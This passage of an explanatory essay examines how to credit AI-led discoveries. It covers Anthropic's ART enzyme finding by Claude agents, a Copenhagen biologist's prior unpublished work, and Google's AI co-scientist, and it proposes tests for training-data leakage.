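Lean could not have caught the missing credit, because a proof can use someone else's construction without naming its inventor and every step will still be valid. The omission doesn't make the theorem less true or less new. But it does affect the third question, because readers who don't know about the earlier work will attribute all of it to the AI. An AI that completes the last difficult part of a long human programme has shown a different ability from one that also invents the programme. To judge which happened, a reviewer has to compare the proof with earlier published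 work, and the reference list is the natural place to start.

### A new enzyme system with an unknown function

According to Anthropic, most of the recent AI discoveries have come in fields where results are relatively quick to verify. Results in biology often depend on slow laboratory work, and no program can certify them.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced its own biological discovery, along with a new research group and laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

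In ART, the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, lies next to a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters of DNA long. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic believes Claude was the first to notice the partner gene and the repeats. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR also has a row of repeats, which holds short sequences that guide an enzyme to matching DNA, but ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

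In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they worked. The "950 agents" in headlines were 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, not necessarily all running at once. The agents recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partners, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

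The question of whether the result is true has a different answer for each part of the claim.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences, in which anyone can count the repeats |
| The repeats give rise to a set of short RNAs | Laboratory tests, and published data from a *Staphylococcus* phage, where a quarter of an hour into an infection they accounted for up to 8% of its RNA |
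| The enzyme is active | None yet |
| The enzyme works on those RNAs | None yet |
| The system can edit genes | None, beyond its resemblance to systems that cut, copy or paste DNA |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the find as a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. Resemblance is a good reason to do the experiments, but it can't replace them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota as saying the results "don't demonstrate gene editing". Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further investigation. These two views are compatible, since Engelhart was describing what the tests had shown and Zhang was judging whether more tests were worthwhile.

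Another Anthropic project had a clearer test. Claude designed binders, small proteins meant to attach tightly to a chosen target, and two outside firms made and tested them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A laboratory can measure whether a binder attaches to its target and how tightly. For ART, nobody yet knows which measurement would count as success, because nobody knows what the system is for.

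### The Copenhagen researchers' unpublished work

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the system. He called it "essentially the same finding" in a CNN story, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Mestre said his team had studied these enzymes for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models in its research for the last three, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's summary of a New York Times report. His private Claude account contained drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. The team had not published its findings.

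Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its molecular biologists had no access to records of them.

The first answer doesn't contradict Mestre, who never said he had published. Claude's agent searched the literature before filing its report, which guards against the mistake of October 2025, but a literature search can't find an unpublished dissertation. If Mestre's account is right, ART was new to the public record, but a few people in Copenhagen already knew about it. Scientists normally credit whoever publishes first, though two groups can make the same discovery independently.

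The other two answers, if accurate, rule out the most direct routes by which Mestre's work might have reached the agents, through Claude's training or through the biologists who wrote the prompt. But both answers depend on the company's own records, which outsiders haven't examined. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it was used. Outsiders also can't compare the two findings in detail until his team publishes. The public evidence is consistent with an independent discovery but doesn't establish one.

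### How much people guided the search

Mestre thinks earlier scientific knowledge and human direction probably played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says its scientists supplied only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work.

The best evidence for Claude's own contribution comes from the transcripts. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software sorts sequences by features people chose in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to include. Bacterial reverse transcriptases often have a partner protein, so scoring possible partners was a natural plan, but that plan did not include looking for repeats. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".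 It then counted the repeats and compared them with known systems.

Yoon and colleagues also found signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute the discovery to these signals. This is evidence that the model detected the pattern in the sequence. It is weaker evidence about what led the model to look there, since a model that already had information about the repeats would also detect them.

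The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, but people can also influence a result before and after the search. Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and the database, wrote the brief, and followed up ART after the agents had filed their 19 reports. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six people credited on the preprint are senior molecular biologists. Finkelstein considers such systems "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agent more credit because it had worked from a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

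Both descriptions could be accurate. The agent picked out the repeats, and experts had set up a search that made this possible and could recognise that the report was worth pursuing. How much each contributed depends partly on history that a single set of transcripts doesn't cover. If the team had run several searches and rewritten the brief after each, the final brief would contain some of their own judgement about what to look for. One good lead shows that the agents can find something interesting, but a laboratory deciding whether to rely on them would also need to know how many of the other 18 reports were worth an experiment.

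AI can take over more of the process than it did in Anthropic's work on ART, where human scientists did the laboratory work. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, interprets laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the parts of an answer

A similar dispute arose in February 2025, when Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces make their own protein shells but need a tail from a phage to get into a new cell. In work not yet published, the team had found that the pieces can take tails from different phages and so reach different bacteria. Given a short description of the problem,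 the co-scientist ranked this explanation first within two days.

Surprised, Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not, the BBC reported. The magazine *New Scientist* then found that part of the success had a more ordinary explanation: the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team showing that these pieces of DNA steal tails from phages. Penadés said the parts of the answer had appeared in separate publications and the system had put them together.

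The co-scientist's own step was from "they steal tails" to "they steal tails from many kinds of phage, which is how they reach new species". Some headlines wrongly suggested that it found the whole explanation from scratch. The inference was real and correct, but it was a much shorter step than the years of work suggest, because much of that time had gone into experiments. Models made similar inferences when they solved many Erdős problems by combining known theorems.

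The Imperial test had a big advantage over the ART search because its experiments were already finished, so the team could tell at once whether the hypothesis was right. An unpublished result therefore works as a held-out test of research ability if the system hasn't seen it. But the people who wrote the Imperial question knew the answer. Like the people who questioned Clever Hans, they might have given hints without noticing, for example by mentioning only the facts that turned out to matter. To avoid this, someone who doesn't know the result could write the question.

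Anthropic gave its agents a much broader task, which left less room for hints about the repeats. But the company could not check the answer in advance, and it still can't say what ART does.

Two experiments would help settle where the ART finding came from. Researchers could insert artificial repeats into phage DNA, next to genes that nobody has linked to such a pattern, and give the altered database to the same agents. If the agents reported most of these repeats, they evidently could have noticed the real ones without Mestre's drafts. Researchers could also ask Mythos 5, without giving it any sequences, for details about ART that appear in Mestre's drafts but not in Anthropic's publications, much as OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench tasks. Mestre would have to provide those details so that researchers could check the answers. Correct answers would be strong evidence of a leak. Failure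 to produce them would make a leak less likely, though a model can also use something from its training that it fails to recall when asked.
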